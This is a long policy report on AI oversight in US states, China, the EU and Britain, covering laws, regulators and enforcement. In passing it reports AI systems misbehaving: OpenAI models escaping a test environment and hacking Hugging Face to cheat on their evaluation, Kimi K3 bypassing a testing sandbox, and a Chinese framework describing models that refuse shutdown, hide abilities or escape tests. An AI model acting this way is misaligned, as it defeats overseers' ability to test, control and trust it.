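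New York weakened its AI law before it took effect. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that pose certain risks and required companies to report incidents to the public, as the Carnegie Endowment described at the time. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it with amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The law now relies on disclosure, and according to Bot Mutiny, incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

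Companies may report AI incidents more candidly if rivals and attackers can't read the reports. But this secrecy also prevents forecasters from counting incidents in New York. Some near misses won't qualify as incidents at all, because the categories for loss of control and model theft cover only cases in which someone dies or is injured.

### Attorneys general

A state attorney general is the state's chief lawyer, and voters in most states elect theirs directly. The president can't dismiss state attorneys general, but under *Slaughter* he can dismiss the leaders of the FTC at will. State attorneys general are therefore more independent of the White House in enforcing the law against AI companies than almost anyone in the federal government.

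States are already using general consumer protection laws against OpenAI. Florida sued the company in June 2026 and eight more states followed on 14 October, according to an October round-up by the news site Tech Policy Press. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for different ages and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

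These cases begin after people have been hurt, so they are a poor way to prevent a kind of disaster that has never happened. They could still expose how a company tests its models, because each side in a lawsuit can demand documents from the other. WilmerHale advises companies to check that their voluntary commitments are consistent with their duties under state law and with what they tell attorneys general. A commitment made to satisfy the White House could therefore become evidence in a state court.

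Democrats also won attorney general offices from Republicans in Texas, Georgia, Iowa and Kansas. Morrison Foerster expects congressional committee reports to guide state cases. On 17 November, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI rules, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

### The attempts to override the states

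Federal law generally overrides state law, so Congress could remove most of these state powers. It has considered doing so since 2025, and the proposals have changed substantially.

1. **Moratorium, 2025.** The House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate struck it out in July by 99 votes to 1.
2. **Executive order, December 2025.** Trump told the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considered onerous.
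3. **Great American AI Act, June 2026.** Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft. It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of four leading developers twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer groups also objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.
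4. **FRONTIER Act, July 2026.** Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced a narrower bill on the most advanced models, with independent audits and national standards for reporting incidents.
5. **Senate draft, September 2026.** Negotiators proposed a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, in exchange for overriding state AI laws, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports.

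None of these bills had become law by the midterms. The executive order could not repeal a state law by itself. The task force has to persuade a judge that the state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute, and Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI. Despite the order and the threat of lawsuits, SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and New York opened registration that November.

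The moratorium would have displaced state rules without replacing them, which counts as a loss of oversight. The Senate draft contains federal powers stronger than any in SB 53 or the RAISE Act, so enacting it could increase oversight overall. "Pre-emption" is therefore too vague to forecast unless the forecaster specifies what, if anything, would replace the state laws.

### One national standard or many state laws?

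The FRONTIER Act's sponsors argue that a single standard avoids a patchwork of state rules and gives developers clarity, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Their argument has some force, because a company releases the same model in every state and fifty different reporting forms would not make it safer. The federal government also has specialists in nuclear and biological weapons whose classified knowledge no state can match.

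So far, there is little sign of a patchwork of state laws on frontier models. Carnegie Endowment describes the RAISE Act as harmonising with California's law, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks across bills in several states. The complaint about a patchwork is more accurate when applied to state AI laws of every kind, from those on hiring algorithms to those on children's chatbots.

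The better case for state action is that it provides a backup. Suppose that, over some period, a federal overseer has a 30% chance of failing and state overseers in California and New York each have a 20% chance. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 1.2%. If there is also a 10% chance that Congress pre-empts the state laws and leaves the work to the federal body, the chance of having no working overseer rises to 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.012, or about 4%. Almost three-quarters of that risk comes from cases in which Congress pre-empts the state laws.

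The numbers are invented, and real failures are unlikely to be independent. The example also overstates what the states can do by treating them as full substitutes, although none can test a model as the federal centre can. But it shows why a stronger federal law might still leave the country more exposed if enforcement depended on officials whom one president could dismiss. Congress could avoid this by setting national standards and letting state attorneys general enforce them too.

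### Recovery and the forecast

Political will can return long before V-Dem's scores reflect it. The scores for 2026, due in March 2027, will describe a year in which Republicans ran both chambers. The new Congress's investigations will first count towards the 2027 scores, which should come out in March 2028. A forecaster relying on these items could therefore see low numbers for congressional scrutiny for more than a year while committees are issuing subpoenas.

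Informed observers disagree about how much the election will change the law. Hashim expects a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models, to pass in the first few months of 2027. He expects the defeat to make Republicans more willing to defy Trump. He also thinks Trump might sign the bill, because the president may turn on the advisers he blames for the loss, AI companies will probably soften their opposition, and AI's risks are getting more attention. Morrison Foerster considers comprehensive legislation unlikely and expects hearings instead. Its forecast seems more likely to be right about early 2027, since a bill needs votes from at least a few Republican senators, and then either Trump's approval or many more Republican votes to override a veto. Hashim's argument is stronger over two years, especially if there is a serious accident.

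Capacity will take longer to build, whoever wins elections. Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that New York's AI oversight office got its first full-time employee only in September 2026. The RAISE Act takes effect a little over three months later. The state has also backed an AI research centre at Binghamton with $55 million. The centre may train future inspectors, but it has no power over companies. New York could legally fine a developer that files a misleading safety framework in January, but it may have nobody on staff who can tell that the framework is misleading.

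## Who oversees AI in China, and what could weaken that oversight?

China has scored about 0.04 on the Liberal Democracy Index in recent years, so its score can hardly fall further. Its score on the Electoral Democracy Index is below 0.1, so it cannot fall by the more than 0.1 that V-Dem counts as autocratization.

Yet China regulates AI in detail. Companies must register chatbots before offering them to the public and must label the text and images their models generate. The Communist Party directs every regulator, so they have little independence to lose. The regulators could still lose capacity, and the leadership could lose the will to regulate, mostly in ways that a democracy score doesn't measure.

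### The bodies involved

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment. It is also a Communist Party office that, under a second name, serves the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. Xi Jinping chairs that commission, so party leaders can give the CAC orders without going through the cabinet or the legislature.

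| Body | Part in AI oversight |
|---|---|
| CAC | Registers public AI services and enforces rules on content and labels |
| Local cyberspace offices | Take applications, register simpler apps and inspect companies in their area |
| TC260, a standards committee under the CAC | Writes technical standards and a voluntary safety framework |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Promotes the AI industry and leads on ethics reviews |
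| National Development and Reform Commission | Plans the economy and co-writes rules on AI agents |
| CAICT, a state research academy | Tests models against its own safety benchmark |
| CnAISDA, a network of research institutions | Represents China in foreign discussions of AI safety |

CnAISDA is China's counterpart to the American and British testing institutes. Carnegie Endowment traces it to Chinese experts with foreign contacts, who wanted a body that could discuss the most serious AI risks abroad and still fit the politics at home. But Geopolitechs expected a new World AI Cooperation Organization to replace it as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance (*China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*).

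### How a model gets onto the register

Registration began in March 2022 with recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose the next video in a feed. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) describes how officials then extended it to AI-generated images and voices and to large language models. For a new chatbot, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. The company works out whether the rules apply. They cover services for the public in mainland China that could shape opinion or mobilise people. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes that they leave out internal research and use.
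2. It carries out a security assessment, which covers the legality of the training data and whether the output fits "core socialist values".
3. It applies through its local cyberspace office, and the CAC completes the registration.
4. It displays the model's name and registration number where users can see them.

An app that only calls on a registered model goes through a simpler local procedure.

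TC260's 2024 technical document sets the tests for these assessments. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones. The document lists 31 risks, from content that violates socialist values to discrimination and breaches of privacy. TC260 also asks companies to pay attention to biological weapons and to models that copy themselves, but the document sets no test for either. A national standard with the same purpose, GB/T 45654-2025, has since replaced the document.

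TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) report the official summer totals for registered generative AI services. The latest totals are in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Registered AI services | Added in two months | Registered apps that use them | Added in two months |
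|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June | 988 | 120 | 598 | 68 |
| 31 August | 1,112 | 124 | 731 | 133 |
| 31 October | 1,245 | 133 | 955 | 224 |

The CAC completes about two registrations a day. It reports the number of approvals but not refusals, so the steady rise in registrations could mean that officials are efficient or that the assessment is easy to pass. The local offices' workload has grown much faster, with more than three times as many new apps in September and October as in May and June.

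### Labels, campaigns and fines

Since September 2025, providers have had to put a visible label on AI-generated content and a hidden one in the file's metadata. In April 2026 the CAC summoned the operators of three ByteDance products, including the video editor CapCut, for failing to label content properly (Jiang, 2026, *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*). The penalties were light for a company of ByteDance's size. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) mentions warnings, orders to fix the problem, and penalties for the individuals responsible.

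The CAC also runs campaigns against AI products that break the rules. In July, it reported that in about three months it had dealt with more than 14,000 such websites, apps, agents and other products, along with 26,000 accounts. It had also deleted more than six million pieces of content and removed nine open-source datasets. The campaign's targets included failure to register. A later round led to action against 5.6 million posts, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 apps, according to the OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026), an incident database entry with an automatically generated summary.

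These figures show that the CAC is willing to act and has the staff to act often, but they don't measure how much illegal content remains. They also come from the CAC itself, which ran the campaign.

### Rules on dangerous capabilities

China's rules on AI capabilities are newer and much looser than its rules on content. A model could pass every content test and still be able to break into a power company's network. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that Chinese rules cover AI output more completely than any other regime it compares, but don't cover agents, the AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. The conclusion about agents is slightly too harsh, because three Chinese agencies issued guidelines on them in May 2026.

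| Document | What it asks for | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics review measures, April 2026 | Committees review AI projects before they proceed, with a second expert review for some high-risk ones | Binding |
| Guidelines on agents, May 2026 | Developers improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour | Policy guidance |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20, in force since January 2026 | The state strengthens its monitoring and assessment of AI risks | No new duties for companies |
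| Emergency response guidelines, September 2025 | Companies prepare for AI security incidents | Voluntary |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Developers and users manage a long list of risks, including loss of control | Voluntary |

The ethics measures go furthest because they cover research that the registration rules exempt. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that the measures apply to universities, research institutes and companies, but that their effect will depend on details still to come. The newsletter's publisher, the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, sits on a TC260 working group, so it is well informed but not fully independent. AI Safety in China also notes that the emergency guidelines mention frontier risks only briefly.

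TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is the most explicit official Chinese document on the subject. It describes models that refuse to shut down, hide their abilities from testers or escape from a test environment into real systems. It calls for research into common rules on catastrophic risk but makes promoting innovation the top priority. In an interview reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng explains that the framework isn't compulsory, but regulators can judge companies against it.

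Testing is moving in the same direction. CAICT extended its safety benchmark to frontier risks in early 2026, according to AI Safety in China. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that authorities started building a state-led benchmark in July. But none of the documents in the table clearly requires a company to prove before release that its model can't help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Chinese standards allow but do not require developers to commission outside safety assessments, according to AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

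Companies therefore still make some of the most important decisions. In August 2026, the developer Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of its model GLM-5.3 by two weeks because it judged the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Once a company publishes the weights, anyone can copy and modify the model, and no regulator can recall it. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* also found in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed voluntary international safety commitments in Seoul had fulfilled them, though compliance elsewhere was patchy too.

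It is unclear how seriously the top leadership takes these dangers. Xi warned of AI "loss of control" at a Shanghai conference in July 2026. DigiChina's *Forum* calls this his first known mention of the risk in connection with AI, but casts doubt on whether the leaders use the term as AI safety researchers do. According to AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank had ranked loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon.

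### The technology crackdown and its easing

Chinese regulation can become much stricter or more lenient within months when the leadership changes its mind. On 24 October 2020, Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later, the authorities halted the share sale of his payments company, Ant Group, which would have been the largest in history. In December, the competition regulator opened an investigation of Alibaba and fined it less than four months later, whereas the European Commission took almost seven years to impose its first big competition fine on Google. In July 2021, the CAC opened a review of the ride-hailing company Didi two days after its shares began trading in New York, and soon ordered app stores to remove its main app.

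The government eased enforcement almost as quickly as it had tightened it. In March 2022, after share prices had collapsed and with growth slowing, Vice-Premier Liu He promised more predictable regulation. Didi could sign up new users again in January 2023, and Ma sat in the audience when Xi met leading entrepreneurs in February 2025. Yet the government strengthened the competition law in August 2022, months into the easing, so anyone who tracked only legal texts would have expected tougher enforcement.

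In December 2023, regulators published draft limits on spending in online games, and the largest games companies lost tens of billions of dollars in market value in a day. Reuters reported that the official in charge of the sector lost his post, and the draft disappeared from the regulator's website within about a month.

In *High Wire* (2024), the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that China's top leaders notice a problem late, after it has grown large. To prove their loyalty, agencies then enforce the new line too zealously, the economy suffers, and the leaders order a retreat. On this account, both the strictness and the reversals happen because nobody between the leaders and the regulators can moderate them.

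One argument for concentrated power is that it produced AI rules quickly. China's rules on generative AI took effect less than nine months after ChatGPT appeared, while the EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law. If Xi decided that a model was too dangerous to release, officials could probably stop the release within days, without a new law or a court case. Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium China, sees tighter rules and a willingness to slow model releases as part of a decade-long strategy, which would make a sudden retreat less likely.

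The speed depends on the leadership continuing to care about overseeing AI. A recession, or an American lead that alarmed Beijing, could change its priorities, as the slump of 2022 did. The register has been steadier than the campaigns, probably because the leadership values control of political content for its own sake. It doesn't value limits on dangerous capabilities in the same way. Those limits cost companies money, and the public wouldn't notice if officials stopped enforcing them.

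### Agencies, cities and purges

Political scientists have long described the Chinese state as "fragmented authoritarianism", a term associated with Kenneth Lieberthal. In such a system, the centre sets policy only in outline, and ministries and local governments bargain over the details. AI policy fits this description. Seven authorities issued the generative AI rules, ten issued the ethics measures, and three issued the guidelines on agents. Joint rules may reflect good coordination, but they also make it easy for each agency to leave hard problems to the others. The industry ministry has the most obvious conflict of interest, since it promotes the companies whose ethics reviews it supervises.

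Parts of the state also disagree about whether China should have a general AI law. Three groups of Chinese scholars have proposed drafts, but in April 2026 two articles in state media argued against such a law. In August, a senior Foreign Ministry official told a UN meeting that China was speeding up its research on broader AI laws.

Final rules can be softer than drafts. The draft rules on AI companions required a human to take over conversations in emergencies such as suicidal thoughts. In the final version, the CAC and four other agencies replaced this with a looser duty to intervene. But they also made the rules for children stricter, so the industry didn't get everything it might have wanted.

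Local governments are more exposed to the industry's interests. Shanghai's own list had 211 registered generative AI services by 3 August 2026, according to TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services, taking total to 211* (2026). Cities compete to attract AI companies, and some own shares in them. In March 2025, state-backed funds in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in Zhipu, now called Z.ai. A city that owns shares in a developer has a reason to want its cyberspace office to be quick and lenient. No public case shows a city shielding an AI company from the CAC, but such a case would be unlikely to become public.

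Purges could also remove experienced regulators. Lu Wei, the first head of the CAC, went to prison for bribery in 2019. Investigators detained the industry minister Xiao Yaqing in 2022, and his successor, Jin Zhuanglong, disappeared from public view around the end of 2024 and later lost the post. Some of these officials may well have been corrupt, and removing them could improve regulation, but even justified purges are likely to affect the officials who remain. *Frightened Mandarins* (Erik Wang, 2022) found that anti-corruption investigations led Chinese local officials to approve less land development. An AI official who fears investigation might likewise delay decisions, or approve whatever the leadership seems to want.

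### Whether bad news reaches the top

Research gives good reasons to expect information problems, though it seldom separates the effects of one-man rule from those of autocracy in general. *Dictators and their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011) argues that competent subordinates are better placed to betray a ruler, so an insecure ruler prefers loyal ones and gets worse advice. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martínez, 2022) compares official growth figures with satellite records of night-time light and estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%.

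The best Chinese evidence on oversight concerns air pollution. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) studied what happened when the central government replaced readings that local officials could influence with automatic monitors. Reported levels of coarse particles rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. Local officials had been hiding the problem, but the central government found out and fixed the measurement without a free press or an opposition. The equivalent for AI would be a central laboratory that tests models itself instead of relying on companies' own assessments.

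Reporting systems can still fail when officials are afraid. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built a network for hospitals to report unusual infections directly to Beijing. The New York Times found that in Wuhan in late 2019, hospitals deferred to local health officials, who kept early cases out of the network. Police also reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning his colleagues. An engineer who found that a Chinese model had escaped its test environment would face similar pressures. Courts can't strike down the CAC's rules, no opposition party can demand the agency's files, and censors can delete any warning the engineer posts online.

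Foreign tests and open weights partly make up for this. Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a testing sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute in August 2026, and the international press could report it. Outsiders can examine any Chinese model whose weights are public, but not those that companies keep private.

### What Beijing and Washington agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. Trump's visit to Beijing in May ended without a signed agreement on AI (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). Fudan University (2026) was more hopeful, saying the meeting had brought AI into a more practical strategic dialogue.

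At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to continue that dialogue and to discuss a way to notify each other of AI incidents, according to Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*. The White House said both leaders would use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Xi called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump said he would leave American regulation unchanged. They took similar positions in November, when Trump rejected global AI regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

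After the November meeting in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. Neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Nothing public shows whether an officer who approves a list of 100 targets in one minute would satisfy it. In 2024, by contrast, the White House published the statement by Xi and President Joe Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

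A working incident channel with the United States would also help oversight inside China. Chinese leaders would have to learn of an accident before they could notify the US government, so they would have another reason to demand honest reports from companies and local offices.

### Signs of weakening

A forecaster can follow Chinese oversight without a democracy score, mostly from official publications.

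| Indicator | Sign of trouble | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Register of AI services | The two-monthly notices stop, or approvals jump suddenly | CAC website |
| Draft and final rules | Duties on dangerous capabilities disappear between versions | Published drafts |
| Enforcement by type | A year passes with no action over a dangerous capability despite public evidence | CAC notices, state media |
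| Senior regulators | The head of the CAC or the industry ministry misses public events or leaves unexplained | State media |
| Leadership language | Speeches drop human control and stress only growth | Party documents |
| Foreign and private tests | Outsiders find dangers that Chinese testers have not reported | Testing institutes, Concordia AI |

Absences of senior officials may be the earliest warning sign, since Jin Zhuanglong disappeared from view months before he lost his post. Leaders' statements are easy to follow but hard to score, because officials can repeat a slogan long after they stop enforcing the policy behind it. Outside tests are the best check on capabilities. According to a headline in AI Safety in China (2026), Concordia AI's monitoring project reported in August 2026 that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. There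 is little data for the enforcement indicator so far, because the CAC's published campaigns have dealt almost entirely with content.

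## How secure are the AI overseers of the European Union, Britain and South Korea?

The European Union can order a developer to hand over a model, take it off the market and pay a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. But when those powers took effect in August 2026, the unit that would build cases against developers had 36 people. Britain has a well-funded team of testers who can't compel a company to do anything. South Korea passed a national AI law about three weeks after its president tried to impose martial law, but it has put off fines until at least January 2027.

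### Who enforces the EU's AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can do many kinds of task. A system is a finished product, such as software that ranks job applicants. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most systems. They can inspect source code, demand corrections and impose penalties, according to the Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*.

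Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York.

| Rules | When they apply | Main enforcer | Maximum fine, whichever is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
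| Eight banned practices, such as social scoring | Since February 2025 | National authorities | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent or child abuse material | Since 2 December 2026 | National authorities | €35 million or 7% |
| Duties for general-purpose models | Since August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | AI Office | €15 million or 3% |
| Labels on chatbots and deepfakes | Since 2 August 2026 | National authorities | €15 million or 3% |
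| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as CV-sorting software | From 2 December 2027 | National authorities | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | From 2 August 2028 | National authorities | €15 million or 3% |

The European Commission's *AI Act* lists the banned practices, and Bureau of AI's *EU AI Act Fines* explains that the fines are maximums. These maximums are far larger than American ones. A developer with €20 billion in yearly turnover could be fined up to 3% of it, or €600 million, while California can fine it at most $1 million per violation.

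According to Yicai, the AI Office can first demand documents, then evaluate a model and require access to it, then order the company to fix a problem, and finally impose a fine. It can also have a model withdrawn from the market. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the office cannot yet act against some of them.

### The first months of enforcement

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a secure test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They did it to cheat on their own evaluation, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post.

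The Act may not fully cover such an accident. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation which found that the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. A developer that lost control of an unreleased model, with serious consequences outside its laboratory, could therefore dispute whether the rules applied.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes a change from a cooperative approach to one that expects companies to have their paperwork ready. He is a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, so he saw the change at first hand. The office also asked developers of the most powerful models about their extra duties. It has opened channels for complaints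 and whistleblowers, which could help it learn of the next accident before the company makes it public.

According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their safety incidents: how many had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

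By late November, the Commission had publicly done no more than ask questions. Several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to use the remaining powers, up to fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, which the EU can do little to check. Uuk's newsletter comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for strict AI rules, but politicians from the centre have been critical too. Axel Voss, a German conservative and an ally of Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

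It is too soon to call the AI Office lenient after four months, given how slowly the Commission's competition cases have moved. If the Office has opened no case by August 2027 despite public evidence of breaches, that would count as a loss of will under the one-year cut-off.

### A small team and a political boss

The AI Office's safety unit had grown to about 40 people by September 2026, according to the New York Times investigation. *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), from the Czech website AI Founders, reports that eight think tanks have asked for 160 by 2030. It predicts that enforcement will depend on complaints until the team is much larger, because so few officials can't check every company systematically.

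The Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and in 2025 the AI Office offered contracts worth about €9 million for help with testing dangerous capabilities. That is close to the American centre's entire yearly budget. But the office still needs officials who can judge the contractors' results. The office is funded through the Commission, so it has no separate budget to compare directly with those of the British and American testers.

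The AI Office also has little independence, because the Commission both controls it and negotiates trade with the United States. In December 2025, the Commission fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million under a different law, the Digital Services Act. Within weeks, the US government barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed that law, from entering the country. Officials who recommend fining an American AI developer know that the US might respond with tariffs or visa bans. No public evidence yet shows that fear of retaliation has stopped an AI case, but a case that the Commission never opened would leave little evidence.

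### The Digital Omnibus

The EU has so far retreated most clearly on high-risk systems. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the AI Act, in November 2025, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026. The Council gave final approval on 29 June, according to the law firm Garrigues. The amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

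The Omnibus delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months and those for AI in regulated products by a year. Leaseurope, which represents the leasing industry, notes that the new dates will not move automatically if technical standards are late. Lawmakers would have to pass another amendment to delay them again.

Supporters' practical argument was that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that tell companies how to comply, a gap described in Toolmint's *EU Reaches Provisional Agreement on the "Digital Omnibus"* (2026). Without those standards, a hospital or bank could spend a lot of money on a system and still not know whether it was legal. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) says the aims were to simplify the rules, lighten the regulatory burden and respond to acknowledged problems in putting the Act into practice.

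Critics attacked the delay from both sides. Civil society groups warned that it would weaken AI governance at a critical time, according to Foxxelabs' *EU's Digital Omnibus Threatens to Push AI Act Compliance Past August 2026*. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes and only postponed the problem. If she is right, the pressure for another delay will return before December 2027.

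Plenty of evidence shows that companies and the US government wanted weaker rules. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The next month, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. Shortly before the Commission published its proposal, the Financial Times reported that the Commission was considering a pause under pressure from large technology companies and the US government.

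It is much harder to show that American pressure caused the delay. The missing standards were a real problem, and European companies had lobbied for a delay too. The choice of which rules to delay also suggests that Europe's own worries about competitiveness mattered more. The duties for general-purpose models, which affect the leading American developers most directly, became enforceable on schedule. The Omnibus mainly delayed rules that apply to thousands of European manufacturers, employers and banks.

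The EU's Omnibus postponed rules, which counts as a loss of will. But it also added a ban and, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), expanded the AI Office's enforcement role. The law may have slightly strengthened oversight of the risks from advanced models, but job applicants rejected by biased programs will have to wait longer for protection.

### Countries without a working authority

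EU countries had until 2 August 2025 to name a market surveillance authority, which polices AI systems on sale, and a notifying authority, which approves the organisations that certify them. The Future of Life Institute found that by 17 June 2026 only nine of the 27 countries had named both. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had named neither, and the other 12 had only a draft law, an announcement or one of the two authorities.

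Nord and colleagues count seven EU members as autocratizing, which makes a rough comparison possible.

| Status in June 2026 | Seven autocratizing countries | Other 20 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Both authorities named | Hungary, Italy, Slovenia | 6 |
| Partly settled | Romania, Slovakia | 10 |
| Neither named | Croatia, Greece | 4 |

If autocratization made no difference, we would expect about 2.3 of the seven to have named both authorities and about 1.6 to have named neither. In fact, three named both and two named neither. With so few countries, a modest effect is still possible, but autocratizing countries clearly don't account for most of the delay.

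A country can score highly on democracy and still have gaps in its AI oversight, as Denmark shows. Denmark has one of the three highest Liberal Democracy Index scores, and it passed its law naming the responsible authorities on time. Yet when the rules on labelling deepfakes took effect in August 2026, nobody in Denmark had the job of enforcing them. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reports that the government had introduced a bill to fill the gap, but it lapsed when the country held an ordinary election in March. The head of the Danish data ethics council said that a citizen who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain.

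Viktor Orbán's government named Hungary's authorities by decree in 2025, and chose the minister for enterprise development to police the market. The Act requires these authorities to be independent and impartial, which is difficult for a minister whose job is to promote business. The Future of Life Institute counts Hungary's status as "clear" because the authorities have been named, but its count doesn't measure whether the minister would act against a friendly company. Hungary's change of government in April 2026 may matter more for that than the formal designations do. Healthy democracies also give ministers roles under the Act, though. Ireland made its enterprise minister the single point of contact and one of its notifying authorities.

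Some countries have caught up since June. Germany's law took effect on 29 July and gave its network regulator a central role, according to Techkoll's *Tysk lag om AI-förordningen gäller från 29 juli, Bundesnetzagentur får central roll* (2026). The Commission can take the remaining countries to court, but naming an authority is easier than hiring people for it who understand AI. The high-risk rules will also give each authority far more work in December 2027.

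### Britain's testers

Britain's AI Security Institute began as a taskforce in 2023 and is part of the government's technology department. In 2025 it had an annual budget of £66 million and more than 100 technical specialists on its staff. It also has priority access to national supercomputers. It is much better equipped than the EU's safety unit or the American centre, whose budget is about an eighth as large.

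The institute has used that capacity to test dozens of models, and in December 2025 it published a report on trends in their abilities. Its testers found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined. It has also published findings that were awkward for developers.

Parliament has never passed a law establishing Britain's AI Security Institute, so ministers could close it or change its work without a vote. They already changed its focus this way in February 2025, when they replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute continued to work on dangerous capabilities, and the narrower task may even have helped its testers. In 2023, the government disbanded the advisory board of its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which also had not been established by law, and few people outside the field noticed.

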